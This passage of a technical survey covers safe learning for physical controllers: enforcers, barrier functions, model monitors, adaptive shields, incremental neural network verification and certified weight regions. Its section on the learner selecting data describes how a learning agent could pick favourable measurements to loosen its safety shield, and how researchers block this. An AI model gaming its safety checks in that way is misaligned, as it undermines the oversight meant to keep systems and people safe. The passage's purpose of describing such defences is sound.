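In the first experiment, the learner began in mid-air with all its parameters set to zero, so the drone immediately went into free fall. The enforcer applied full thrust near the floor, and the drone hovered. The learner made little progress at first, partly because data collected while the enforcer was in control contained little information about the learner's own commands. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed the target path, which alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The enforcer's range stayed at ±1.5 m/s², so this flight tested the safe set but not the learning of the bound.

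The second flight tested both. After 10 seconds, the enforcer took about two seconds to compute a new disturbance range and a larger safe set. The larger set was too permissive. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new range, and the confidence check repeatedly kept it from flying low. With 20 seconds of data, the enforcer computed a third safe set, between the first two in size, and the drone resumed following its path without further interventions from the confidence check. The flight shows that a bound learned from little data can be wrong, and that the drone needed the confidence check to compensate.

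In the third experiment, the researchers turned on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. Without the confidence check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected area. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so the disturbance grew as the drone descended. The drone could therefore detect it while there was still room to climb, but a gust at full strength would have given less warning.

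These were real flights, which makes them stronger evidence than most simulations in this field. But there were few of them, the model had only two variables (height and vertical speed), and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's full state. An enforcer that has access to only part of the state has further limits. Adding variables also requires much more computation, because the grid grows exponentially with their number. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of this approach, deals mostly with methods that learn V by reinforcement learning. These methods avoid the grid, but their safe set is only as reliable as the learned approximation of V.

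### Safe sets that grow through experiments

Fisac and colleagues' enforcer learned from whatever data the flight produced. An enforcer can also choose experiments to enlarge its safe set. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) does this for the region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its resting point. The method starts with an approximate model and a Lyapunov function, then runs experiments that explore the real region and, with high probability, stay inside it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to a policy that improves as data accumulate.

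A simple invented system shows how the set grows. Its state is a number x. In the model, the controller halves x at every step, but the real system adds an unknown error. The learner's measurements cover all x between −1 and 1 and establish that the error there is at most 0.1. Outside that range, the largest possible error grows by 1 for each unit of distance from the nearest measurement.

For x > 1, the next state is therefore at most

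x/2 + 0.1 + (x − 1).

This is less than x as long as x < 1.8. (Very close to zero the error may push x outwards, but never beyond 0.2.) The same argument works for negative x, so the learner can safely experiment anywhere between −1.8 and 1.8. If it finds that the error is still at most 0.1 in that range, it can repeat the calculation with measurements up to 1.8, which raises the limit to 3.4 without the learner having to visit any state it had not already shown to be safe.

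Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process to bound the error and replace the size of x with a Lyapunov function. The safe set is the largest region, bounded by a single value of the Lyapunov function, in which that function must decrease even under the worst error in the confidence range. The algorithm takes its next measurement at the point in this region where the result is most uncertain. They prove that the estimated region stays inside the true one and that the chosen experiments never take the system out of it. The algorithm eventually finds the largest region that the given Lyapunov function and a chosen level of remaining uncertainty allow. In a simulation, it improved a neural-network policy for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

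The theorem assumes a limit on the "norm" of the model's error, which is large when the error is big or changes abruptly. In the invented example, the corresponding assumption is that the error grows by at most 1 per unit of distance. Measurements can show that such a limit is too low, but no finite number of them can show that it is high enough, because the error could change abruptly between measured points. With a low limit, the safe set grows quickly but may be wrong, while a high limit can leave the learner close to where it started.

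### Control barrier functions

A barrier function is another way to describe a safe set. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. To keep h from becoming negative, the enforcer requires every command to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. As the state approaches the boundary, the permitted rate shrinks, and at the boundary h may not fall at all. Switching enforcers like Simplex typically wait until the last moment and then apply the full fallback, whereas this rule slows the system down gradually.

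For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, g − v²/(2b). When the car accelerates at a (negative for braking), h changes at the rate −v − va/b. Substituting this into the inequality gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At the boundary, where h = 0, the limit is −b, which is full braking. With a gap of 50 m, a speed of 20 m/s and b = 5 m/s², h is 10 m. If α is 2 per second, the limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If α is 1 per second, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder.

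When a proposed command breaks the inequality, the enforcer replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. For many mechanical systems the inequality is linear in the commands, so finding the nearest command is a quadratic program, a standard problem that a computer can often solve many times per second. For the car, the enforcer uses the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the limit. When α is 2, it changes a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to 0 and leaves gentle braking unchanged.

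The inequality describes one instant, but a digital controller holds each command for a whole step. With α = 4 per second, the inequality would allow the car in the example to accelerate at up to 5 m/s². After half a second at that rate, the car would have 39.4 m left but need 50.6 m to stop. Designers must therefore choose a smaller α or check the effect over the full step.

The barrier function also contains the braking rate, so it can be as wrong as any other model. Adaptive versions make h depend on what the system has learned as well as on its state. If the car's maximum braking rate is known only to be at least 4.5 m/s², then h is 5.6 m, and with α = 2 the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. When measurements raise that lower bound to 5 m/s², h becomes 10 m and the car may hold its speed.

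A change in the other direction is dangerous. If the bound falls from 5 to 4 while the car is 45 m from the obstacle, h drops from 5 m to −5 m at once, and no command can bring the car back into the safe set in time. An adaptive barrier function therefore needs either a bound that never has to be loosened or a permanent margin that covers the worst possible error in the estimate.

Finding a barrier function for a complicated system is hard. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and others that uses only affine barrier functions, which have flat boundaries. These functions are easy to compute, but they must be very conservative to remain safe because a flat boundary fits a curved safe set poorly.

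### Checking whether a proved model still fits

An enforcer can also keep its model fixed and monitor whether reality still matches it. The tool ModelPlex derives monitors from models that engineers have proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a given point. The proof covers a controller that may brake at any time but may accelerate only when enough distance remains. From this description, ModelPlex can extract an action check, which for the train is the same inequality that a Simplex system uses for the car.

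ModelPlex can also produce a check of the plant, which tests whether the model allows the change from the previous state to the current one. Suppose that in the model, full braking slows the car by at least 4.5 m/s². After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be no more than 17.75 m/s. If the car measures 18 m/s, the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², so the proof no longer applies to this road.

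Engineers then have to decide what the system should do without a valid proof. Fisac and colleagues' drone falls back on its safe action. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method, justified speculative control, gives the learner more freedom. As Könighofer and colleagues describe it, the learner may take only provably safe actions while the environment behaves as the proof assumes. When the environment behaves differently, the learner may also try other actions, including unsafe ones. The proof gives no reason to trust the fallback in situations it does not cover, and the learner may have found a better action. Training can include a measure of how far the system is from the modelled behaviour, so that the learner tends to steer it back to states where the proof applies. This lowers the risk but gives no guarantee.

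Neither answer is better in every case. Full braking is still the best available action for a car with weak brakes, although it may not be enough. If a robot's fallback assumes firm ground, continuing with it on ice could be worse than trying something else.

These monitors can also detect the problem too late. In the example at the start, the car's enforcer assumes a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and lets the car drive at constant speed until 40 m remain. Until then, no measurement contradicts the model, because the car has not braked. The monitor reports a mismatch only after full braking has begun, when the crash is unavoidable. To prevent this, the car would have to test its brakes earlier, while a poor result would still leave room to stop.

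### RSimplex for damaged plants

Damage can change a plant much faster than wear or weather. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended the Simplex architecture to cases where the complex controller fails and the plant changes, possibly at the same time. An ordinary Simplex system may not keep the plant safe in such cases, because its safe set and fallback controller were designed for the undamaged plant.

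RSimplex has a verified monitor that estimates how far the plant departs from its model. The monitor has access to the command the plant received, so it can subtract the command's expected effect from the observed motion. Wang and colleagues prove that, whatever commands the complex controller issues, the monitor's output equals the true disturbance after a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations. This is useful when the controller learns, because a new policy does not register as damage.

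The system switches to the fallback if the estimated disturbance exceeds what an undamaged plant could produce, or if the plant is about to leave the safe set. The fallback subtracts the estimated disturbance from its commands. It cannot cancel the disturbance completely, but Wang and colleagues prove that the plant stays within a fixed distance ε of the path an undisturbed plant would follow. They shrink the safe set by ε so that the real plant stays within its limits.

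Tests of the design used a simulated aircraft whose pitch a controller had to keep stable. In 5,000 runs with damage that made the disturbance about three times as strong, the monitor detected the change within 0.2 seconds 99.9 per cent of the time. But it missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times per second, because the filter removed most of the signal. The other switching rule would still catch this failure when the aircraft reached the edge of the safe set, although recovery would take longer.

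In another test, the complex controller began to issue random commands after 0.25 seconds. The disturbance monitor did not respond, as the theory predicts, and the safe-set rule switched to the fallback at 0.56 seconds. The fallback then kept the aircraft within its limits through two episodes of damage, at 1 and 2 seconds.

RSimplex learns the current disturbance, but Wang and colleagues assume that the designers already know a bound on the disturbance for every possible kind of damage, and a minimum time between failures. A large bound can leave the safe set empty. Wang and colleagues also exclude failures of sensors and of actuators, the devices that carry out commands. For the car, the theory could therefore cover a headwind or an unexpected slope, but not worn brakes.

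### One proof for every parameter value

The methods above either recompute the safe set as data arrive, which takes time, or rely on bounds that never improve. Feng and colleagues do the computationally demanding proof once, before release, using symbols for the unknown numbers. After that, only the numbers need to be filled in from the data.

In one version of their train example, a commanded acceleration u produces a real acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller can command braking of at most B. The enforcer keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and from these it knows that the train can brake at a rate of at least

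(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

The proof shows that the action check is safe for all values of θ and φ that satisfy the bounds. If B is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.4, the guaranteed braking rate is 3.6 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs 55.6 m to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.92 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 4.5 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 44.4 m. Nobody has to repeat the proof when the bounds change, and the enforcer only evaluates a formula. In the experiments, the shield added no more than 15 per cent to the running time of training.

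Feng and colleagues require that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. The enforcer therefore accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one, so the safe set can grow but never shrink.

The bounds come from noisy measurements, so each has some probability of being wrong. Suppose a sensor measures the braking rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the designers tolerate one wrong bound in a million. A lower bound from a single reading must be 2.4 m/s² below the reading. A bound from the average of 25 readings needs only a fifth of that margin, so an average of 4.6 m/s² gives a lower bound of about 4.1 m/s².

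The system begins with a "safety budget", the total probability of failure that the designers accept. Each new bound uses part of it, and when none is left, the bounds stay fixed. The agent can continue to learn its task within the last valid bounds, and the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is still no more than the original budget.

Unknowns can also vary from place to place, as the slope of a railway track does. The designers must then supply a limit on how fast the slope's effect on acceleration can change along the track. If the limit is 0.01 m/s² per metre, a reading taken 30 m back is valid at the current position with an extra margin of 0.3 m/s². Averaging many readings reduces noise but includes readings from farther away, which need larger margins. A learned "inference policy" decides which readings to combine and how much of the budget to use, and a poor decision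 wastes budget but cannot make a bound invalid.

Feng and colleagues compared agents with no shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a shield that did not learn. The table gives the return (total reward) after training and the average number of crashes the unshielded agents had during training.

| Task | Return without a shield | Return with the adaptive shield | Return with the non-learning shield | Training crashes without a shield |
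|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on irregular tracks with an accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train on regular tracks with a noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed. On the single hill, learning recovered about half of the return lost under the fixed shield, and in the other train tasks and the aircraft task it recovered roughly 80 to 95 per cent. These are some of the clearest measurements of how much freedom a learned model can restore. The absence of crashes is less informative because the simulated environments satisfied the proofs' assumptions.

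In the river task, the robot did not know where the bridge was and could see it only from nearby with its lamp on. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. The aircraft similarly learned to find out whether the other aircraft was following the standard avoidance rules, so that it could avoid unnecessary drastic manoeuvres. A car that tests its brakes early would also be acting to gain information.

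A system can also be too conservative because the proof is too coarse to show that a state is safe, even though the model is accurate. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the region proven safe, the fallback takes over, and a program analyses what the fallback would have done from the state the command would have led to. If the program can prove that state safe, it adds it to the region, along with all the states the fallback would reach from there. If not, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region and adds this to the fallback as a patch. The region therefore grows towards the states that the learned controller's commands would reach. The method requires no statistical assumptions, but it depends on a fixed model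 of the plant.

### When the learner selects the data

Standard confidence bounds assume that nobody selected the measurements for their values, but a learning agent might do so. It has an incentive to select favourable readings if it earns more reward when the shield is permissive. If a bound from one reading is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a bound from the most favourable of 25 independent readings is wrong 72 per cent of the time.

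Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the measured values from the inference policy. The policy knows which measurements exist and where the system took them, but has to decide how to use them before the shield reads their values. The shield also doesn't reuse a measurement in a later step, because it may already have influenced where the agent went next. Keeping the bound valid therefore means discarding some useful data.

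Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem covers experiments the algorithm chooses itself, if the assumed limit on the model's error is correct. Fisac and colleagues use the Gaussian process in a Bayesian way, so the choice of measurements does no harm if the prior is right. But they also refit the settings of that prior to each new batch of data. After a short flight through calm air, the disturbance may appear smaller or smoother than it is elsewhere, which could produce a safe set that is too large, like the one their drone computed after 10 seconds. Feng and colleagues criticise Gaussian-process methods because the guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to validate.

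Hiding the values does not help if the agent never visits the conditions that matter. Suppose a car has only braked gently. Commands of 1 and 2 m/s² produced exactly 1 and 2 m/s², so a linear model predicts that a command of 5 will produce 5. But on a wet road, the tyres may begin to slip at 4. The measurements were accurate and the statistics were correct, but the linear form of the model was wrong outside the range the learner had tried. A Gaussian process would usually give highly uncertain predictions for hard braking, which would keep the car cautious but allow it less freedom.

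### When the world changes

A bound that only tightens is valid only if the unknown quantity stays the same. Feng and colleagues assume this for the whole period over which the enforcer collects its data. Suppose the car learns on a dry road that it can brake at 4.8 m/s² or more. At 20 m/s, its enforcer then starts braking 41.7 m before an obstacle. If rain lowers the rate to 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 8.2 m/s, because the enforcer still relies on measurements that were accurate only for the dry road.

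For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less, just as distant ones do. The method that Feng and colleagues use for slopes could also apply to time. If the braking rate can fall by at most 0.01 m/s² per second, a bound of 4.8 m/s² drops to 4.2 m/s² after a minute without new measurements, and the required gap at 20 m/s rises to 47.6 m. Without regular brake tests, the required gap would keep growing. The car would also have to start braking early enough to allow for any further decline before it stops. The maximum rate of change is also an assumption, which the designers have to get right.

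Sudden changes are harder to handle because an enforcer can detect one only after it has begun to affect the system. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 42 m from an obstacle when it learns that it now needs 50 m to stop, it is too late to avoid a collision by braking. If the braking rate could drop from 4.8 to 4 m/s² at any moment, the enforcer has to assume 4 all the time, and the car gains nothing from measuring 4.8.

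## Rechecking a neural network after each update, 2018 to 2026

Gordon's agents could recheck a changed plan quickly because each mutation altered only one transition. A training step on a neural network usually changes many weights slightly, often in every layer, so researchers needed other ways to check whether an updated network still has a property proved for the old one.

### What a verifier proves

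*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) treats a trained network as a function f. Engineers choose a set of inputs and a set of safe outputs, and the verifier must show that f(x) is safe for every x in the input set. The input set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover it.

Suppose a car's learned controller requests an acceleration of

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

in m/s², where x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings between 0 and 1. The invariant is that f never exceeds 1. With positive weights, f is largest when both readings are 1, so its maximum is w₁ + w₂. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.9, which is safe. If learning proposes 0.55 and 0.48, the maximum becomes 1.03, and an update check has to refuse the change or scale it back. The change raises the maximum by 0.13 when only 0.10 is available. Applying ten thirteenths of it gives weights of about 0.515 and 0.485 and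 a maximum of exactly 1. Random testing could easily miss the problem, because only about 1 in 590 pairs of readings makes the unscaled update exceed the limit.

Real networks have several layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The simplest way to bound such a network's output is to start with the range of each input and calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer. These interval bounds include every possible output, but they can also include impossible ones. For example, suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. Each neuron's range is 0 to 1, so the interval upper bound on the output is 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the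 same time.

Branch-and-bound search removes this error by splitting the problem into cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that splits on whether the input to a ReLU is negative. In the example, if x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the same limit applies. The verifier thus proves that the output never exceeds 1 after one failed bound and two successful ones. If a case fails and the verifier finds a real input that breaks the property, it reports that input and stops. If it finds none, it splits the case again.

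The verifier needs to split a neuron only if the neuron's range before the ReLU includes both negative and positive numbers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call such neurons unstable in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. With n unstable neurons, the search may have to examine 2ⁿ cases, and the number it examines depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first.

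An update invalidates the proof, even if the property still holds, because every range in the proof was calculated from the old weights. Ugare and colleagues note that existing complete verifiers had to start again after even a slight change to the network, and that developers therefore still relied mainly on test accuracy.

### Reusing the old proof

Cheng and Yan save the range of values recorded for each layer in the first proof. Each layer maps its range into the next layer's, and the last range contains only safe outputs. After an update, the verifier checks whether each layer, with its new weights, still maps its saved range into the next layer's. If every layer passes, the safety property holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

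This often works because the recorded ranges are wider than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the interval bound for a neuron is 12 when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. When the designers extend the inputs to 1.1 because the system has met new conditions, the bound rises to 12.4, which is outside the recorded range. But an exact calculation over the first two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the later layers need no new check.

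When the input set is enlarged, Cheng and Yan also use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. If the constant is 100 and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can change by at most 2. If the old outputs were between 1 and 8, the new ones must be between −1 and 10, which is acceptable if the safe range is −10 to 10.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car whose network converts a camera image into a single number, which determines the next waypoint. Because of the limits of existing tools, they verified only the layers after the convolution layers, which do the first stage of image processing. Rechecking fine-tuned versions took between 4.19 and 8.52 per cent of the original time in three cases and 37.52 per cent in a fourth. Rechecking with enlarged inputs took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent. The fine-tuning figures count only the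 slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation was smaller. The property held after every update, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation a failed check adds. After a failed check, the verifier has to compute wider ranges from the failed layer onwards until they fit inside the old ones again, and at worst it must verify the whole network.

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, reuses the case splits instead of the ranges. In their small example, the verifier needs nine bounding steps, four of which fail and lead to splits. For the updated network, IVAN starts with the five final cases, so it needs five steps. Dropping splits that helped little the first time reduces this to three. IVAN still bounds every final case with the new weights. If an old split no longer helps, the verifier has to split further and takes longer, but it cannot accept a false proof.

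On classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a verifier that started from scratch. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it was 3.8 times as fast, and the largest single speed-up was 43-fold. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), such methods require the old and new networks to have the same architecture and similar weights. Long stretches of learning between checks could therefore reduce the savings. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) speeds up frequent checks during operation by exploiting the similarity between successive problems.

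Das and colleagues studied when reuse is worthwhile. Their experiments concern many questions about one network, not updates, but the trade-off is similar. A template is a stored range at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If the range for a new question fits inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In their cost model, the speed-up is

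1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k the layer with the template, ρ the fraction of questions that fit, and c the cost of making and comparing templates as a share of ordinary verification time. Take seven layers, a template after the second and c = 0.1. If 80 per cent of the questions fit, verification is 1.9 times as fast. If only 10 per cent fit, it is about 3 per cent slower than without templates.

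A template that fits many questions has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them, which may make the template too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool estimates the match rate from a small sample and skips templates when they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores combinations of ReLU cases that the search has ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. These combinations are harder to reuse after an update, because one that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

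### Keeping the weights in a proven region

Engineers can also prove that a property holds for every setting of the weights in a region. The learner can then update the weights within that region without a new proof.

In the two-weight example, the safe region for positive weights is w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1. Larger networks have no simple formula, so researchers often use a box, which gives each weight its own interval. The largest box with equal intervals centred on 0.4 and 0.5 lets each weight move by 0.05, because its worst corner is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1. Clipping changes the proposed weights from 0.55 and 0.48 to 0.45 and 0.48, which gives a maximum of 0.93. Clipping takes almost no time, but the box also excludes some safe weights, such as 0.51 and 0.48. If the designers expect w₁ to change more, they can let it move by 0.08 and w₂ by 0.02, and the clipped weights are then 0.48 and 0.48.

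Wołczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, used boxes to limit catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. A car that learned to drive in winter, for instance, must not forget how to handle snow over the summer. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, has two phases for each task:

1. It trains the weights in the usual way, but keeps them inside the box left by the previous task.
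2. It takes the widest box around the new weights that fits inside the old one, and shrinks it until interval bounds show that every network in the box classifies enough of the training examples correctly.

Each new box lies inside the previous one, so later learning cannot break an earlier guarantee. In one run, the network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on its first task. With a threshold of 95 per cent of that figure, its accuracy on those examples could not fall below about 90.5 per cent.

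The table compares average accuracy after five tasks with that of two methods that give no guarantee. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on all the tasks together.

| Test | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF | All tasks together |
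|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, network told which task it faces | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Digits, not told, two classes | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits, not told, ten classes | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs, told | 72.6% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

InterContiNet did better than EWC in all four tests, so hard limits need not hurt performance more than soft ones. But LwF did much better on the photographs, which suggests that constraining a network's outputs can let it learn more than constraining its weights.

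The guarantee is also weaker than an invariant because it concerns average accuracy on the training examples. A network with 90.5 per cent accuracy could still misclassify a critical image. InterContiNet cannot use batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal signals using running statistics, because nobody can predict those statistics. The box can only shrink, but in a test with 20 tasks the network could still learn at the end.

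In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region of weights they can certify, because a region that contains only the current weights is always valid but permits no learning. They then move any proposed update to a point inside the region, whatever data or training algorithm produced it. After several tasks, the weights must lie in every task's region.

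Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for ignoring the error that comes from checking a finite sample. Suppose designers check a finished region on 10,000 fresh examples and find that every network in it classifies at least 95 per cent correctly. If they accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a standard statistical bound guarantees only about 93.1 per cent accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Accuracy could be lower still in driving conditions that the sample doesn't represent. In tests that included image recognition and hate-speech detection, the researchers report that their method avoided forgetting as well as or better than methods without guarantees.

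### Certified updates to a policy

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply weight regions to reinforcement learning. They start with a policy that is safe on one task and retrain it for another without losing its safe behaviour on the first. The designers supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to a forbidden state at the next step. A program uses the rule to list every state with at least one unsafe action. It then finds a large box of weights for which the policy prefers a safe action in all these states. During retraining, the algorithm clips the weights to this box after every step.

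"Prefers" means that the most probable action is safe. This condition is awkward to optimise because a tiny change in probability can switch the preferred action, so Anisimov and colleagues use a stricter one. If a state has M safe actions, their total probability must exceed M/(1 + M). With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3, so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe one is below 1/3. The stricter condition rejects some safe policies. For example, a policy that gives the safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one 0.40 fails the condition, even though it picks a safe action.

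In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes, and the second task has the holes in different places. Averages over ten training runs were:

| Retraining method | Safe choices in dangerous states of the old task | Safe attempts at the old task | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
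| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The restriction did not reduce performance on the new task here. In a second environment, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt also matched unrestricted retraining on the new task, with a reward of 0.96. On an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, it performed slightly worse on the new task but remained safe on the old one. These problems are very small, and in Frozen Lake the agent was told which task it faced, which makes it easier to keep the two behaviours separate.

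The guarantee covers only the old task, so it doesn't stop the agent from falling into the new holes while it learns where they are. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but an agent that explores sometimes takes others. These gaps are serious for an agent that learns in operation, and an action check could fill them.

The labels must also account for events far enough in the future. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 35 m from an obstacle, a one-step rule would label every command safe, although the car can no longer stop in time. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, which would exclude such states. They also argue that a shield alone may hide a policy's loss of safe behaviour. Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers support this concern, since they failed once the researchers removed the enforcer.

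### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives a good picture of current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams. A typical task is to check whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Other tasks are to check whether a network's outputs stay within safety limits.

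The 2026 benchmarks included the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each; VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights; and a vision transformer, which uses the same general architecture as language models. The tools cannot necessarily prove or disprove every property of a network that appears in the competition. A large network with a tiny input region can be easier to verify than a small network with a wide one. Zheng and colleagues write that direct verification of large foundation models still faces severe scaling problems, and developers of such systems mostly have to rely on tests.

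The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound search with bounds tighter than those from interval arithmetic, and runs on graphics processors. The competition's organisers allow up to six hours per benchmark, for example 100 questions at 3.6 minutes each. Checks this long may be acceptable for a weekly update, but not for a controller that changes its weights every second, where clipping the weights to a region certified in advance is more practical.

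Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an update with a calculated maximum output of exactly 1 could produce an output slightly above 1 in the car. In 2026 the organisers began to classify counterexamples separately if they break a property only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001, and these no longer count as evidence against another tool's proof. Designers can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.999.

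Ladner and colleagues also describe a new format for stating properties that can involve more than one network. Engineers could use it to ask whether an updated network's output ever differs from the old network's by more than a given amount.

### One premise in a larger argument

A proof about a network's inputs and outputs does not cover the system that contains the network. Cheng and Yan prove that the waypoint number stays within a range, but the waypoint could still be off the track. Zheng and colleagues argue that proved properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. A controller's output also affects its next input, so Sasaki and colleagues (2026) distinguish VNN-COMP, which covers networks by themselves, from a separate competition on complete control loops.

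Zheng and colleagues' answer is to write each component's property into its interface contract and to combine these contracts into an argument about the system. At 20 m/s, for example, the car's enforcer that reads only gap and speed has to start braking below 54.35 m, because it allows for the engine's full 2 m/s². If a proof shows that the network never requests more than 1 m/s², the limit falls to 52.15 m. The argument then has four premises:

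- The network never requests more than 1 m/s².
- The car never accelerates harder than the network requests.
- The brakes provide at least 5 m/s².
- The measurements of gap and speed are correct.

If learning changes only the network's weights, engineers have to recheck only the first premise. If they skip this check and the weights become 0.55 and 0.48, then in the worst case the car starts 52.15 m from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.03 m/s² for half a second. Its stopping distance is then about 6.5 cm longer than the remaining gap, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s.

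In this example, a line of code that limits the request to 1 m/s² would guarantee the same premise whatever the network's weights, without a verifier. Proofs about the network itself are more useful when no simple rule can correct its output, as with a network that has to recognise pedestrians. But the property is also hardest to state in those cases, because nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

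## Aircraft, industrial plants and what regulators permit, 1967 to 2026

Researchers tested most of the methods above in simulation, where the enforcer's model of the plant was usually correct. Real equipment adds electrical faults, slack in the controls and people who react to the machine. The best-documented cases are two NASA aircraft whose controllers changed during flight. In later projects, engineers revised learned agents between flights of a military jet, and Google let learned models run the cooling of its data centres.

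If a controller is retrained between flights, engineers can test the new version before it flies, but a controller that changes in flight may reach settings that nobody has tested.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 14 km and released. It could climb above 100 km, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to turn an aircraft, so small thrusters turned it instead. As the plane descended, its tail surfaces quickly went from having almost no effect to having a strong one.

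A controller can allow for this by changing its gain, the number that determines how far the tail moves for a given error in the aircraft's rotation rate. If the gain is 0.5 and the aircraft rolls 4 degrees per second too slowly, the tail moves 2 degrees. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, and an adaptive system set them on the third.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system adjusted its gains. It raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. It did not need to measure speed or air density. It adapted only three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and each had a fixed minimum and maximum.

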